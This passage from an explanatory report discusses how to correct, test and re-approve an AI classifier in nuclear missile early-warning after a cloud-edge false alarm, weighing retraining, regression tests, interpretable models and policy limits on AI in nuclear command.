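| Switch to a readable model | Reasoning that nobody can inspect | Accuracy, especially on raw images | Both models' results on the same recordings |
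| Limit the software to advice | Silent removal of real tracks | The crew's workload and independent judgment | Crews' responses to wrong labels in training |
| Remove the software | All of its errors | The crew's ability to find real tracks among false ones | Missed or late reports in exercises |

If investigators can't decide between two explanations, the safest correction is one that works whichever is true. NORAD made this kind of correction after the unexplained leak of 1979, when it moved testing to separate computers. Suppose the investigators of the cloud-edge alarm can't tell whether the network learned a shortcut or learned from mislabelled clouds. Correcting the labels would help only in the second case. Showing the crew every track beside its raw frames would give some protection in both cases, but it would take up more of the crew's time.

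Changing the threshold is quick and easy to reverse, and engineers can estimate its effect from old scores. The cloud-edge event scored 0.93 against a threshold of 0.85, so a threshold of 0.94 would have prevented the alarm. But if 26 of 650 recorded launches scored between those two settings, the change would make the software miss another 4 per cent of launches, and the next cloud edge might score 0.96 and still cause a false alarm.

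Removing the software would put all the false tracks back on the crew's screens. The crew might then overlook more missiles than before, so removal may not be the most cautious choice.

### Retraining on a single event

Engineers can label the event "harmless", add it to the training data and retrain the network, but this may correct only its response to that event. Training minimises the average error, so one image among 100,000 has little effect, and engineers may copy it many times or give it extra weight. The network can then get the image right by learning any detail that sets it apart, such as the exact outline of the cloud bank. The event would get a low score when replayed, but a different cloud edge could still raise the alarm.

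The cause may lie in the rest of the training data. If a training set of 1,000 launches and 1,000 harmless scenes has a cloud edge in 300 of the launches but only 10 of the harmless scenes, 97 per cent of the scenes with a cloud edge are launches (300 out of 310). Adding the event to the set lowers this only to 96 per cent (300 out of 311). To stop cloud edges from indicating a launch, engineers would have to replace 290 of the harmless scenes that lack one with scenes that have one.

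Engineers can also overcorrect. If they add thousands of examples of harmless cloud edges to the training data, the network may learn that a cloud edge means there is no missile, and miss a real missile rising past a cloud.

It is better to leave the event out of the new training data and retrain on other harmless cloud edges, because the event's new score proves very little if the network was trained on it. If the score falls when the event has been left out, the network has learned something that applies beyond its training examples.

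Retraining can also change behaviour unrelated to clouds. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, notes that a small change to the data may produce a completely different model that is still accurate. Engineers therefore have to test the new version on everything the old one could do.

### A regression test

A regression test checks whether a change has broken something that used to work. For example, engineers might retrain the network on harmless cloud edges, keep the threshold at 0.85, and run the old and retrained versions on the archive.

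| Recordings | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| The original false alarm | Alarm (0.93) | No alarm (0.31) |
| 200 other harmless cloud edges | 120 alarms | 14 alarms |
| 650 past launches | 641 detected | 636 detected |

Sorting the launches by background reveals a problem with the correction that the overall results don't show. The event no longer raises an alarm, similar false alarms have fallen by 88 per cent, and the detection rate has slipped only from 98.6 to 97.8 per cent. The new version detects five fewer launches overall, because it misses nine that the old version detected and detects four that the old one missed.

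| Background | Launches | Detected by old version | Detected by new version | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud edge near the plume | 20 | 19 | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| Anything else | 630 | 622 | 624 | 2 | 4 |

The new version misses eight of the 20 launches near a cloud edge, while the old one missed one. A reviewer should reject it, because it removes the false alarm but creates a blind spot that an enemy could exploit.

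The overall result alone would not have proved this. If losses and gains were equally likely, nine or more losses among 13 changes would occur by chance about 13 per cent of the time, and seven losses in seven changes only 0.8 per cent. Engineers should choose the groups before the test, since one of many groups will probably look bad by chance. Cloud edges are an obvious choice here because the engineers changed the training data for them.

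The test is too easy if the network trained on the same launches. With so few launches, engineers can divide the archive into five parts and train five times, leaving out a different part each time for testing. This tests the training method on launches the network hasn't seen, although the network that goes into service will be a sixth one, trained on all of them.

### Readable models or tested black boxes

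Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that high-stakes decisions should use models simple enough for people to follow, so that nobody has to explain a black box after a serious error. She argues that a separate explanation can't match a black box everywhere, because if it did, it could replace the black box. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and an investigator may not know whether a particular false alarm is one of them.

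Rudin also argues that readable models can be as accurate as other models. COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, needs more than 130 pieces of information. On data from one Florida county, a list of three rules about age, sex and earlier offences was about as accurate. Readability can also help with repairs. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Interpretable results helped the team find mistakes in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions significantly.

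The method behind the three-rule list looks for the model that minimises

share of training examples misclassified + *λ* × number of rules

With *λ* = 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. If one early-warning track in 1,201 is real, a model that labels every track false has an error rate of only 0.08 per cent, so no rule could reduce it by that much. Engineers would therefore have to give a missed missile far more weight than a false alarm when calculating the error.

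Rudin proposes that for some high-stakes decisions, governments should ban black boxes wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce a black box to report the accuracy of readable methods on the same task. A warning command could easily put that requirement in a contract.

Critics reply that reliability matters more than explanation. Doctors, they note, prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and clinical trials disproved the plausible theory that led surgeons to remove as much tissue as possible in breast cancer. In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms. People usually want it for some further purpose, such as justifying a decision or preventing discrimination, which they may be able to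 achieve in other ways.

Both sides can cite the same medical example. A neural network learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. Its developers preferred a less accurate but readable model in which they could correct the weight given to asthma. The network's prediction was right for patients who received the usual care, and would have been dangerous only if a hospital had used it to decide who needed that care.

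The case for relying on test results is strong for false alarms, because thousands of harmless events a month provide plenty of test cases. It is weaker for missed launches, because launches are scarce, and it fails for nuclear attacks, because there are none to test on. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) also warns that even one error may be too many in high-stakes decisions, which makes a low average error rate less reassuring.

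A readable model partly fills this gap. If a rule requires an object to accelerate upwards, engineers can use physics to check that the rule covers any ballistic missile under power, including types nobody has recorded. But they can't tell from the rule whether an enemy would jam the sensor or launch from behind thick cloud. The Soviet software of 1983 was rule-based, and it still classified sunlight as a missile.

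Scarce data also weakens Rudin's explanation of why accurate readable models should exist. If many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one is probably simple, but it may respond to an attack differently from the others. The proposed ban has a similar problem, because nobody can establish that two models are equally accurate at detecting attacks.

Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity in medical AI matters if it makes a model less likely to work in new conditions or leads doctors to make worse decisions with it. The same test suits a warning system, where both problems are likely. By that test, a readable model is preferable whenever it performs about as well as an opaque one on the available recordings, because engineers can at least examine how it would treat an attack.

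### Accuracy on sensor data

Whether a readable model performs about as well as an opaque one depends largely on its input. Rudin's best examples use tables of meaningful measurements, whereas a warning system starts with infrared frames and radar signals. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review, still describes more readable models as generally less accurate.

*Learning Interpretable Rules from Neural Networks* (Seifi, Sukianto and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of recognising five hand gestures by radar: written rules, a neural network that learns a list of rules, and a black box. The first column gives F1 scores, which combine misses and false alarms. The second gives average results after the researchers adapted each system to individual users.

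| System | General version (%) | Adapted to each user (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules | 79.7 | 94.9 |
| Rule-learning network | About 90 | 93.1 |
| Black box | 95 | 90.2 |

The black box did best before adaptation and worst after it, but its task was harder because it also had to detect whether anyone was making a gesture. It is safer to conclude that readable systems can come close to a black box's performance on this kind of data, though written rules may need a lot of adjustment first. A warning command could adapt its rules to each satellite, but it could not adapt them to an attack it has never recorded.

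The rule-learning network used distance, speed, two angles and signal strength. The Space Force's false-track software uses similar measurements, so a readable classifier is a realistic option there. Learned rules can still be hard to read. In the original design, the network's rules contained about 240 conditions. Seifi and colleagues cut this to about 56 by changing the training. After adaptation, the average was 27 conditions in five rules, which an engineer could check in an afternoon.

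Interpretable models are harder to build for raw images. Prototype networks compare parts of an image with examples learned in training, and add up the similarities to reach a decision. Rudin reported in 2018 that they were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were built from. But in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) consider it an unresolved challenge to build truly interpretable models as accurate as black boxes, and note that black boxes usually do better on images. Prototypes can also come from the background of an image, so an interpretable network might still use a cloud edge, although an engineer could spot that prototype and remove it.

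Results on other sensor data are encouraging. *An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR* (2025) splits a radar-image network's features into physically meaningful components and reports accuracy comparable to other methods. *INSHAPE* (2026) classifies measurements over time by finding short, characteristic stretches of a curve, and had the highest average accuracy of the methods it compared on 158 datasets. A plume's changing brightness is also such a curve, but none of these studies tested missile warnings.

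A model can also look interpretable when it isn't. Concept bottleneck models first score named concepts, such as "rising" or "near cloud", and then base their decision on those scores. *Clarity* (2026) found that in such models, more accurate decisions often came with less accurate concept scores. *Enhancing Interpretable Image Classification Through LLM Agents and Conditional Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports that these models could classify images accurately even with 512 random words as their concepts. The scores must have carried useful information that had little to do with the words. Before trusting a concept called "rising", engineers should therefore check that its score is high for objects that rise and low for objects that don't.

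Developers could combine the two approaches, using a neural network to find bright points in the frames and a readable model to classify the tracks those points form. If a track caused a false alarm, engineers could read why the model had classified it that way. They would need experiments only to find out why the network had detected the points.

### Whether to use AI in nuclear warning at all

Even an accurate, readable model may be unsuitable for nuclear warning. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025) lists six conditions that make a use of AI in nuclear forces less risky. The right-hand column applies them to software that sorts infrared tracks.

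| Condition | Track-sorting software |
|---|---|
| Low stakes | No: an error could start or suppress a warning of nuclear attack |
| Similar commercial use | Partly: companies use satellites to detect wildfires |
| Time for people to review the output | Barely: the crew has about three minutes |
| Clear right answers | Yes for most test launches, no for attacks |
| Separable if it fails | Yes, if the crew can still see unsorted tracks |
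| Independent means of limiting the harm | Partly: radar can contradict a false alarm, but only later |

Lin considers a use of AI more advisable the more of the conditions it meets, but does not combine them into a score. By that standard, track sorting is fairly risky, though its designers can reduce the risk by keeping the unsorted tracks available and the radar assessment independent.

Lin also argues that an AI combining all early-warning data would almost certainly have taken NORAD's 1979 exercise data for a real attack. That is likely if the AI had read the same contaminated display. But an AI receiving data directly from the sensors might have noticed the contradiction, as officers elsewhere did. The example is a better reason to check where a model's input comes from than to exclude AI altogether.

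In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) expects people to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little after disappointments or accidents, even while it improves. In this conceptual model, their trust comes to match the technology's performance as they gain experience. Horowitz acknowledges that some technologies do not follow this pattern.

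According to the model, returning software to service after a false alarm could be dangerous, because a crew that remembers the alarm may dismiss the corrected software's next warning even if it is right. Horowitz suggests that slight mistrust could help protect against automation bias in missile warning. Trainers can measure whether a crew's mistrust is slight enough by giving the crew a mixture of right and wrong labels and counting how many of each it accepts.

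Governments' willingness to take such risks may depend on whether their nuclear weapons could survive a first strike. Horowitz argues that states confident they could retaliate after one have less reason to use AI in dangerous ways. Lin makes the related point that a government might feel pressed to launch land-based missiles before incoming warheads could destroy them. The same classifier error is less dangerous in a country that can wait before deciding whether to launch.

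Scharre and Depp (2026) concluded in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Some nuclear projects continue, such as cybersecurity for command networks. Scharre and Depp also see modest progress on human control, including the November 2024 agreement between China and the United States that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Such pledges may not cover warning software, because, as Lin notes, it is unclear whether keeping a human "in the loop" includes assessing early-warning data.

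Some proposals go further than pledges. According to Horowitz, in 2025 the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain proposed legally binding limits on AI in nuclear command and control. A moratorium on advanced models anywhere in nuclear command would be stricter. The best argument for it is that no test can establish how a model will behave in a nuclear attack, and an error could do unlimited harm.

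Lin doubts that states could verify any such agreement, because inspectors can't tell what a computer does without seeing the code it is running. That is a serious objection to a treaty, but a government can protect itself from its own software's errors without knowing what its rivals are doing. A moratorium would also need to define carefully which software it covers. If it covered only large, general-purpose models, it would stop a language model from writing threat assessments but leave a small infrared classifier in place. Extending it to all machine learning would remove software that might help crews find real missiles. It seems easier to justify banning language models from writing threat assessments while strictly testing software that detects missiles.

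### Minimum evidence for a return to service

The reviewer who decides whether corrected software may return to service should not belong to the command that wants it back, for the same reason that fail-safe reviews must be independent. At a minimum, the reviewer should require the following.

| Evidence | Reason to refuse |
|---|---|
| A replay that reproduces the original output | The replay fails, and the correction depends on one explanation of the event |
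| Written predictions for new scenes resembling the event | The same error recurs in scenes where engineers predicted it would not |
| A regression test by missile type, season, satellite and background | The new version loses detections in any group without a good explanation |
| Test recordings kept out of training, with labels checked against other sources | The right answers come only from the crew's own logs |
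| A trial on live data, disconnected from the crew's displays | New kinds of error appear |
| A comparison with the best readable model | The readable model does about as well |
| A crew exercise with wrong labels, and another without the software | The crew accepts most wrong labels or can't work without the software |
| Conditions for withdrawing the software, set in advance | Nobody has the authority to withdraw it |

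A live trial tests for false alarms much better than for missed detections. At the Space Force's published rates, a three-month trial would include about 19,500 events but only 16 real launches. If the software missed none of the 16, its true miss rate could still be as high as 17 per cent. Three months would also leave out most of the year's sun angles, and sun angle mattered in the Soviet false alarm of 1983. Engineers should cover the missing angles with archived frames from other seasons, or continue the trial for a full year.

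The old version should keep running in the background after the new one enters service. Whenever the two disagree, an analyst can examine the track. One confirmed launch that only the old version detected should be enough to trigger a new review.

If the cause of the event is still unknown, the software may return only in a role where a repeat of it would do limited harm. For example, it could label tracks, but not hide them or contribute to a combined threat score. The approval should name the permitted role, the exact software version and the satellites it covers, and lapse when any of these changes.
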